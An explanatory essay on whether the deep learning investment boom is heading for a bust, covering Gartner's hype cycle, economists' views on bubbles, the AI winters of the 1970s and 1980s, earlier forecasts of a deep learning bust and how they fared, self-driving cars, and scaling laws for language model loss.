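# Is the Deep Learning Boom Close to a Bust? The Arguments, the Evidence and the "Shoeshine Boy" Signs

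## What a hype cycle, a bubble, a bust and an AI winter are

In deep learning, the method behind today's artificial intelligence, engineers train a neural network with many layers on large amounts of data. Companies have spent heavily on it since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and for most of that time the share prices of AI companies rose too. Some investors, economists and AI researchers think the boom is near its end, but they disagree about why, and often about what will end.

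A neural network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training begins with the numbers set at random. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, is trained to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. Further training then turns the model into a usable assistant.

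Scaling means improving a model with a larger network, more data and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run it. Companies can buy much of this, for example by ordering more chips, and the approach has worked often enough that they plan years of construction around it.

The chips sit in data centres, and the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in February that worldwide spending on data centres would pass $650 billion in 2026, up 31.7% from nearly $500 billion the year before. Not all of that is for AI, though Gartner named demand for AI servers as a driver. Most of the cost of a data centre is capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after its running costs and capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI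 chips, are among the borrowers. Chip suppliers also invest in or lend to customers who then buy their chips. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's own money funds part of its sales.

### The hype cycle

Gartner also drew the best-known picture of how enthusiasm for a technology comes and goes. David Gerard, a system administrator and technology writer, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is of use to a company's IT department. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted Fosdick's graph for a report in 1995. The resulting curve, the hype cycle, plots expectations over time, and Gartner divides it into five phases:

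1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product to sell.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the publicity yields some success stories and, often, scores of failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment: trials disappoint, interest wanes and some producers fail. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early customers.
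4. Slope of enlightenment: more companies work out what the technology is good for and pay for pilot projects, while second- and third-generation products come out.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Innovations often take three to five years to move through the hype cycle, and some "fall off along the way", according to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). Anyone using the curve as a forecast needs to know how many fall off.

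Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, could find no study comparing two decades of Gartner's charts with what later happened, so he did one himself. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times republished, starts with the 1995 chart. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming became so common that people no longer remark on it, emergent computing vanished, and speech recognition, which people then thought almost ready, took decades longer. In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany thinks people believe in the pattern because they remember old predictions as better than they were and remember successful technologies more easily than failed ones. Gerard also notes that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been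 at the peak.

Academic studies have also found problems with Gartner's hype cycle. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) tracked 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports for 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar cells and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it, the paper also compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and search requests. It strongly criticized the approach. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences". *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente and colleagues, 2013) found that patterns of hype varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity.

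Other evidence supports the curve. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which broadly went through all five phases. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was not among them. The findings may conflict partly because researchers measured different things. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) point out that the curve's vertical axis sometimes stands for expectation and sometimes for visibility. News counts measure visibility, so a mismatch between them and the curve could mean that the curve is wrong or that news is a poor gauge of what people expect. The choice of sample also matters, because a list that no longer includes failed technologies will make recovery look normal. A burst of excitement followed by disappointment does seem to be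 common, but the evidence for a later recovery is too weak to treat it as a law.

People rely on the hype cycle curve when they say that AI is at the peak, so a crash is next, or that it is in the trough, so recovery is next. Gerard objects to the second forecast in particular, because a technology in the trough has yet to prove that it has any substance. The graph encourages such forecasts because a new version each year places technologies in the news at precise points on the curve, as Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle* describes.

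AI also has no single place on the curve. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) put AI in the trough of disillusionment for the whole year. Yet Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, at the peak of inflated expectations. In September Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, at the peak too, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026). The curve does not track spending either. Gartner's January statement also forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. Gartner later raised the forecast to $2.7 trillion, with generative AI still in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*.

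### Bubbles, and whether anyone can see one

A bubble is a market in which prices are far above what the assets will earn, and stay there because buyers expect to sell at a higher price. Economists differ over which part of that definition to stress. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) identifies a bubble by how investors behave. News of rising prices "spurs investor enthusiasm which spreads by psychological contagion from person to person", and the stories that might justify the prices grow as they spread. An observer could in principle watch this happen, and the old market story of the shoeshine boy who gives stock tips rests on that idea. In a "shoeshine boy moment", someone notices that people far from a market are now speculating in it and takes this as a sign of the peak.

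Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Robert Shiller, thinks the word "bubble" explains nothing. WABE's *What's A Bubble?* describes his view that a market price reflects the collective wisdom of everyone trading, and that if prices were clearly too high, investors would stop buying before the excess got out of control. "A bubble has to be something with a predictable ending," he told Chief Investment Officer, in *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*. A price that rose and then fell does not qualify, because unforeseeable bad news also makes prices fall. Fama suspects that warnings about bubbles seem successful because people remember the ones that came true. People are always saying that prices are too high, he remarked in a 2010 interview that Econlib (2015) quotes, and "when they turn out to be right, we anoint them."

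Chief Investment Officer gives the standard example of a warning that came too early. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in share prices in late 1996. An investor who sold everything then would have missed more than three years of large gains.

Greenspan's case is strong evidence against claims to know when a crash will come. It is weaker evidence against the claim that an asset costs more than it will earn, which can be true for years before the price falls. Fama could fairly answer that such a claim must still predict something, if only poor returns over a stated period. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood et al., 2018) took up that challenge with statistics on what followed past surges in share prices. By the same standard, anyone who calls the AI boom a bubble should be able to say what will happen, by when, and what would show the claim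 to be wrong.

### Four things that "bust" can mean

A bust is a large fall after a boom, and in arguments about AI people use the word for at least four events.

The quickest kind of bust is a fall in share prices, which can happen within days and without any change in the technology or in anyone's building plans. Investors call a fall from the latest peak a drawdown. They call a drawdown of 10% a correction and one of 20% a bear market.

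A fall in investment takes longer than a fall in share prices. Companies cancel data centres and chip orders, and venture capitalists stop funding start-ups. This affects builders and chip makers directly, whereas a drop in share prices affects them only if it makes money harder to raise.

A stall in capability means that new models stop doing better than old ones, or do better only at a cost that no one will pay. Tests of the models would reveal it, but share prices might not reflect it, at least for a while.

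The last is a collapse of research funding. If interest in AI research also collapses and stays low for several years, the result is called an AI winter, a name researchers in the 1980s took from "nuclear winter". Historians usually count two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

These events do not always happen together. Corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by about 49% between 2014 and 2015. But AI capabilities kept advancing, and in March 2016 DeepMind's deep learning program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. No research winter followed, and few people now remember the fall in investment.

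That 49% comes from Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, who in 2023 proposed a measurable test of whether an AI winter has arrived: a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. The test is useful because people who disagree about AI can bet on it. But as Grunewald pointed out, investment could halve and then recover while the technology kept improving, so the test would count some episodes that hardly look like a winter. It would also miss some painful downturns. A 40% fall from data-centre spending of $650 billion would cost chip makers and builders $260 billion a year in orders without meeting the 50% threshold. The result also depends on which total one uses, because Gartner's figure of $2.52 trillion for AI spending covers far more than the stakes and acquisitions that make up corporate investment.

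### The argument for a coming bust

Stripped down, the case that deep learning is heading for a bust has three premises:

1. Deep learning is near the limit of what it can do.
2. Companies are spending more on it than the value it delivers.
3. Investors will notice the gap and withdraw their money.

The conclusion is a fall in investment, and with it in share prices.

The claim about spending has to be that the assets will not earn back their cost before they wear out or go out of date. A gap between this year's spending and this year's sales proves little, because anyone who builds a factory spends before earning. Gartner (2026) estimated in October that owners of AI data centres would have to take in a total of $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to pay for the investments already announced, cover the cost of financing them and earn a 12% return. If companies keep spending at their current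 pace, Gartner added, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that the owners would have to write down its value in their accounts. Judging progress towards the $8.5 trillion requires knowing which revenue figure a company is quoting. Many AI companies quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's sales multiplied up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, that is well above what it has collected in the past twelve months.

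Fama's objection applies directly to the claim that investors will withdraw. If outsiders can see the gap between spending and revenue, investors have seen it too, and they are still investing. They may believe that later revenue will close the gap, in which case a bust would require a disappointment that has not yet happened. Or they may expect to sell to someone else first, which is the bubble case. Those who predict a bust need to explain what will change investors' minds.

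A limit to deep learning could cause a bust, since models that stop improving would put a ceiling on future sales. But a bust could also happen without one, because companies can overspend on a technology that works and keeps getting better, as they did on the internet before the dot-com crash of 2000. Customers may adopt AI more slowly than builders assumed. According to Gartner (2026), only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, and it expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Competition may also push prices so low that the benefit goes to users and little of it to data-centre owners. Rapid progress can even make the owners' problem worse, because each better chip lowers the rent they can charge for last year's chips.

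Debt makes timing matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neocloud must pay $30 million a year in interest, repayments and running costs. Its revenue is $10 million in the first year and doubles every year after that. It falls short by $20 million in the first year and $10 million in the second, then makes money from the third. If lenders stop funding it after the first year, it goes bankrupt even though the technology is improving, its revenue is growing and it has only one more year of losses ahead. If this happens across the industry, investment falls steeply even though AI capabilities haven't stalled.

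A limit on progress would not be enough to cause a bust alone, either. If progress stopped tomorrow, businesses would still have years of work in putting existing models to use, and investors kept funding self-driving cars long after the first promised dates had passed. But a limit would affect what happens after a bust. If overbuilding caused the bust, the technology would still be improving and investors would have a reason to return. A real ceiling would remove much of that reason and make a winter in research more likely.

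Even if all three premises are true, they don't show when a bust will come. Predicting the timing requires a further claim, that certain signs, such as a shoeshine boy giving stock tips or some modern equivalent, show that a bust is near. Company accounts and tests of the models can help assess the premises, but they cannot settle whether the signs work. That depends on how often such signs appeared before past crashes and how often they appeared when no crash followed.

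## Earlier AI busts and earlier forecasts of a deep learning bust

People who expect an AI bust usually point to two earlier ones, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Researchers lost funding both times, and in the 1980s an industry that sold AI software and computers also collapsed. Neither bust involved deep learning, but some of its critics have predicted a deep learning bust since 2016, and their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

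### The 1970s: translation, Congress and the Lighthill report

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. During the Cold War the US government wanted computers to translate between Russian and English, and sponsors funded the work generously from 1954 to 1966. That year a committee of seven scientists concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. Funders pulled out, and the field came to "a virtual end" for over a decade, according to the linguist W. John Hutchins, quoted in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*.

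The rest of AI research also lived on very few sponsors. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, according to the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Most of that went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to deliver something specific. Then Congress told the agency to fund only work with a direct military use. (Popular Science dates the order to 1969, Haigh to 1973.)

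AI research in Britain suffered a setback in 1973 with a report by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. He supported work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding the ambitious attempt to combine the two in a science of machine intelligence. The Science Research Council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

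Researchers had made their field easy to criticise. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Theorists later found that most of the problems AI programs had to solve, such as planning and game playing, belonged to a class for which nobody knew a method that stays fast as the problem grows. A program that solved a toy example could therefore be useless on a real problem.

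Haigh nevertheless thinks that the "first AI winter" never happened. SIGART, the AI group within the main American association of computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what people usually call the worst years, it had 3,500. The whole association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches. He also finds it unclear whether an attack on one lab in Edinburgh set off any international collapse.

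He counts people and words, not money, so he has not ruled out a fall in funding. A society's membership can triple while the largest grants shrink. But his figures make a collapse of interest very unlikely, and an AI winter in the usual sense requires both. The 1970s are therefore a weak precedent for researchers abandoning a whole field after a disappointment. They do show that a field with no products to sell and only a few sponsors can lose its funding quickly, for reasons that may have little to do with its results.

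### The 1980s: expert systems and Lisp machines

The second bust was much more like a market crash, because by then companies were buying AI. They mostly bought expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, often a few hundred of them. The engineer loaded the rules into a program that chained them together, then ran test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the answer was wrong. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations of its machines. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

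*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts typical estimates of investment at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Some start-ups sold software for building expert systems, while others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the language in which researchers wrote most AI programs. Governments also invested, partly because Japan had announced a large national computing project. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case.

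Some insiders were already uneasy by 1984, when a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence debated the danger. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing collapses as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Japanese government gives up, every start-up fails, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter", but that he did not think it, or even a milder version, very likely.

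Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and described how it might happen. He said large companies were opening AI groups faster than anyone could train researchers, so they were hiring people who had only read a book on the subject. Those groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would then complain about AI to top Defense Department officials. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, saw "a strong, healthy interest in AI" and expected government funding to continue.

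The worst case began to come true about three years later. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money to numerical calculation. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed. Meanwhile, companies that had bought software to replace experts had found that they needed to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could afford that many.

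The systems were also brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers to cases at the edge of their rules. Even a good one might save little. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it frees up little of the day. Separately, the specialised Lisp machines could not keep up with general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which had far more customers.

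Haigh accepts this as a real winter and thinks it lasted about two decades, much longer than the usual dates suggest. By 2010 authors were mentioning artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The useful parts of expert systems also survived, as ordinary features of database software.

XCON matters here because it worked, yet the industry built on its example still failed. Schank had said he was worried about big business rather than the press, and he was broadly right.

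### Forecasts that deep learning would bust

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about value in his 2016 Overcoming Bias post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He compared deep learning to a better kind of pipe that is so expensive it makes sense only for the very largest pipes. It would allow spectacular demonstrations but bring little economic gain, because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. Deep learning needed a lot of data and scarce specialists, he argued, while most companies wanted to make modest predictions from modest datasets, for which an old statistical method on well-cleaned data would do. He had heard from practitioners that most attempts to use the new methods produced less value than the old ones would have. To the extent that the boom rested on hopes of remaking the economy, he concluded, it "must soon bust".

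The bust that Hanson forecast didn't come. In 2019 some observers worried that DeepMind had cost its parent company, Alphabet, $570 million, but the newsletter article *AI Winter Sets In* found little sign of an impending winter and pointed to the significant revenue that AI was generating. (Its publisher, deeplearning.ai, sells courses in the subject.) Language models later became a larger problem for Hanson's argument. A model is trained once on an enormous body of text, and afterwards a business with no data or specialists can use it for small jobs as well as large ones.

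Hanson's other claim, that deep learning would not remake the economy within two decades, is still open because the period ends in 2036. He also argued that if investors believed in a transformation, AI shares would have risen far more than they had by 2016. By that reasoning, the later surge in AI shares is evidence for a transformation, unless the shares were overpriced.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, concentrated on the technology. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten limits. Deep learning needed huge amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to handle nested structure such as clauses within clauses, and struggled with inferences that went beyond the text in front of it. People could not see how it reached its answers or easily combine it with existing knowledge. It did not distinguish causes from correlations, it relied on the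 world staying stable, its answers were easy to corrupt, and it was hard to build into dependable products.

Marcus traced many of these to one weakness he had shown in a small experiment in 1997, in which networks could fill gaps between their training examples but could not extend a rule beyond them. He trained the networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They then returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, for example returning 14 for 15. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the last output had never had to be 1 during training.

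Marcus warned that if driverless cars disappointed, AI could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding", though he did not say that deep learning would disappear. Over the next three years the cars did disappoint, but the downturn did not come. Some of the limits he described also eased quickly. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after a few examples in its prompt. One of Marcus's examples of a question that no training set would answer was how best to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes, which chatbots can now answer. Opacity and unreliability have been harder to fix, and Marcus still thinks deep learning needs other methods alongside it.

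The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski went further in *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018), arguing that deep learning did not scale. Later image classifiers had used up to 100 times as much compute as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, but on his reading of an OpenAI chart, they had stopped getting much better after the first tenfold increase. He argued that more compute would not help without vastly more data, which in practice came only from simulated games. He also looked for signs that insiders were losing heart, and found that tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, had fallen from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018.

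The argument about scale was the strongest part of the post, but events refuted it within about two years. Models could train on text from the internet because learning to predict the next word requires no human labeling. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and it was much more capable than its smaller predecessors. Piekniewski was right that returns on the standard image test had shrunk, but he wrongly treated that test as representative of the whole method.

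His forecast was also hard to test. In a review five months later, *AI winter*, Piekniewski (2018) called hype "a lagging indicator", so continued excitement did not count against him. He wrote in the same review that Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that had defeated AI systems, was still unsolved. Three days later he had to add that OpenAI had solved it.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the popular press would be running stories about the end of the deep learning era by 2020, and that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts the second prediction as correct because large language models took off in 2023. But he also explains in the scorecard that those models are deep learning models, so the breakthrough came when he predicted but did not go beyond deep learning.

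By late 2019 the mood had cooled. At a weekend meeting of the Foresight Institute, Hanson asked participants to forecast whether DeepMind would lose 20% of its employees within a year. Many took this as his own prediction, but he explained that he had only proposed a question whose answer would soon be known. One sceptical reader put the chance below 15%. DeepMind made no such cut, and in 2020 its program AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins.

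The investor Peter McCluskey, writing at the time, partly agreed with Hanson. He guessed that a small bubble had already peaked among companies exploring AI without a strategy, and he thought the growth in researchers' compute was too fast to last. He expected DeepMind to keep growing, but more slowly. For AI overall, he gave a 10% chance of a clear decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance of clearly no decline and a 50% chance of an ambiguous result. He was willing to bet that researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019, and he would have won easily.

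William Eden forecast a bust in March 2023, in a long Twitter thread explaining why advanced AI did not worry him. He thought that "we are in a classic bubble scenario". Grunewald's reply, *The prospect of an AI winter*, sums up Eden's reasons: AI systems were too unreliable and inscrutable, would not improve much because of hardware limits, and would not make much money. Eden argued that the valuable parts of the economy could not run on answers that were 99% correct.

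In reply, Grunewald asked ChatGPT to sort a list of ten digits, and it succeeded in all five attempts. Two years earlier, GPT-3 had succeeded in none of 50 attempts with one style of prompt and 2 of 50 with another. Eden had said that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, too much for a rival to bear. Grunewald replied that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years, which would close a threefold gap in a little over three years and a fivefold gap in about five, even without software improvements.

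Grunewald's estimate of a 5% chance that investment would halve by 2030 has held up so far, but Eden's argument about hardware has not. Models have improved enormously since Eden wrote. His doubts about profit are harder to judge, because companies can sell a lot of AI and still lose money on it.

| Forecast | What would cause the bust | Signs the forecaster watched | The next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
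| Hanson, 2016 | Better prediction pays only on rare, large problems | Practitioners' accounts of failed projects; modest share prices | No bust; venture funding for AI grew, then levelled off |
| Marcus, January 2018 | Disappointment, with driverless cars a possible trigger | Facebook shrinking its assistant M; press doubts about self-driving cars | Cars late, no collapse in funding, GPT-3 released |
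| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Bigger networks stop improving, and driving exposes it | Researchers' tweets; how often test drivers took over; a fatal Uber crash | Much larger language models worked much better |
| McCluskey and Hanson, 2019 | Companies tire of AI projects; growth in compute slows | DeepMind's headcount; conference attendance; Nvidia's revenue | No large cut at DeepMind; ChatGPT set off a new boom |
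| Eden, 2023 | Unreliable models, slowing hardware, poor profits | Cost of a chatbot query; the pace of chip improvement | Better models and much higher spending; profits in dispute |

### Self-driving cars

McDermott in 1984 and Marcus in 2018 both said the failure of self-driving vehicles could trigger a collapse. The vehicles failed in the 1980s, and DARPA cut the programme. Self-driving vehicles failed again in the 2010s, and those failures were public.

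Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and win regulatory approval by 2021, and Brooks judged both predictions wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). General Motors had predicted 2019 and Ford 2021. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true.

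In 2018, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the delay. He said that to launch in the early 2020s, developers would have to cut safety driver interventions by more than 60% every year, but they were managing perhaps 20% in a good year. A thousandfold reduction takes about seven and a half years at 60% a year and 31 years at 20%.

Investors still put in more than $100 billion in total since 2010, according to estimates cited by Grunewald, including more than $12 billion in 2021, an above-average year. The services then arrived, years late. Alphabet's Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By September it was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Regulators' data show that it completed 1.53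 million driverless rides that month in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The optimists were wrong about the dates, and the sceptics were wrong about the money and eventually about the technology. Brooks had predicted that no city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He concedes that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024, but adds that the cars still need help from remote staff. During a power cut there in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights to request confirmation, the requests piled up, and the cars blocked intersections.

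One of the signs Piekniewski watched was a poor guide. California publishes how often test drivers take over from the software, and in 2018 he treated the poor figures as evidence of a coming winter. The figures then improved greatly. Waymo led in 2019 with 11,018 miles per takeover, and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, later reported nine takeovers in 863,111 miles, or about 96,000 miles per takeover, according to the chip designer EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed it down in December 2024, even though Cruise had the best figure on this measure.

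Investors have not yet done well out of self-driving cars. Brooks puts Waymo's annualised revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, and says the company was considering a stock market listing at a value of around $100 billion, nearly 300 times that revenue. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would provide about 26 million rides a year, roughly 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips that Uber completed in 2025. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that most of the money in self-driving cars would earn nothing for years was right, but the disappointment did not bring down AI.

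The outcome most likely differed from 1987 because the funders were different. DARPA answered to Congress and had other things to fund, while Alphabet and Amazon had large profits from other businesses and could wait. By 2018 AI was also earning money in search, advertising and translation. But continued investment depends on a few owners being willing to wait. Cruise ended when General Motors decided to stop funding it, and Brooks expects that if Waymo and its Amazon-owned rival Zoox both failed, nobody else could raise the money to try again for many years.

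### How much the record should count

Marcus, Piekniewski and Eden all argued that deep learning itself was nearing a limit, and each time it kept improving. That should lower confidence in the next such forecast, though three cases are not many. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and divides by the number of attempts plus two. With no successes in three attempts, it gives the next forecast a one in five chance of being right. The three forecasts weren't independent, since Piekniewski cited Marcus with approval, and counting those two as one raises the estimate to one in four. The rule ignores everything else known about AI, so the estimate is only a starting point.

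The reasons these forecasts failed are more informative than the number that failed. Marcus and Piekniewski described real weaknesses of the networks of 2018, and then researchers changed the training data, the design and the scale. Anyone forecasting a new stall therefore has to explain why the next change won't come or won't work. But optimists can't assume that a successful change will always come, because the brittleness of expert systems was just as real and the field took some twenty years to recover its standing.

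Forecasts that prices will fall deserve more leeway on timing. Greenspan's warning came years too early, but share prices did eventually fall. Piekniewski asked for the same leeway when he wrote that an AI winter, like a stock market crash, is almost certain to happen at a time nobody can predict. That leeway makes no sense for his claim that bigger networks didn't work better, because the claim was about 2018 and anyone with enough chips could test it. Hanson's doubts about value and Eden's doubts about profit deserve it more, because companies can overpay for years before their accounts show it.

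Even then, a forecast of a bust with no date can't be proved wrong, because the bust could always come later. McCluskey and Grunewald gave odds and a period, so their forecasts can be checked. Grunewald's period has about three years left, and a halving of AI investment before 2030 would count heavily against his 5% estimate.

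## Is deep learning near the limit of what it can do?

Piekniewski was wrong in 2018 to say that bigger networks had stopped working better, but he could fairly have complained about how much compute each improvement takes. Researchers measured this in 2020, and many arguments that deep learning is near a limit start from their results.

### The scaling law

They measured pretraining loss. A model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 1% gives 4.6 and 100% gives 0. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the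 average over a long text.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and compared their losses. The loss fell as a power law in compute, in data and in the size of the network, in charts that the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For compute C and a constant k, the result was roughly:

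loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576 times the compute. If the original training run cost $100 million, the new one would cost more than $100 trillion, about what the whole world produces in a year.

Under the scaling law, loss keeps falling for as long as compute increases, but each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the last.

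### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

A model can get much better without its loss halving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. The loss fell 23% between GPT-3.5 and that model. With the 2020 exponent, a fall of that size takes about 200 times the compute.

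One reason is that small differences in loss add up over a text. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for each correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference in total loss is 23, so the better model assigns the correct passage a probability about ten billion (e^23) times as high as the weaker model does.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens became easier to predict. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and 999 are routine. One model gives the decisive token a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%. The loss on that token drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over the solution drops by only 0.0045. That would barely show on a chart, yet the first model nearly always gets the decisive token wrong and the second usually gets it right.

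The loss also has a floor above zero, because no model can be sure which name a programmer will pick for a variable. OpenAI admits that it does not know where that floor is. If it were 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would cut the loss by 5% but close a fifth of the gap to the floor. A loss curve must flatten as it nears the floor, even if the model's abilities are still growing fast.

Loss is still an imperfect guide to ability. OpenAI concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, doubts that lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, because everything about the models was improving at once (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety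 Limits*.

### Better algorithms move the curve

The 2020 law describes one way of training. A better way lowers the whole curve, giving a lower loss for the same compute. DeepMind showed this in 2022 with Chinchilla, a language model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion adjustable numbers. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same compute, and it beat Gopher. A new method that makes training ten times as efficient would cut loss by the same 11% as ten times the chips, and every later training run would benefit.

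Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling law, is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Under the 2020 law, using five times as much compute as GPT-4 would cut the loss by less than 8%, so most of the progress since then must have come from something other than added compute.

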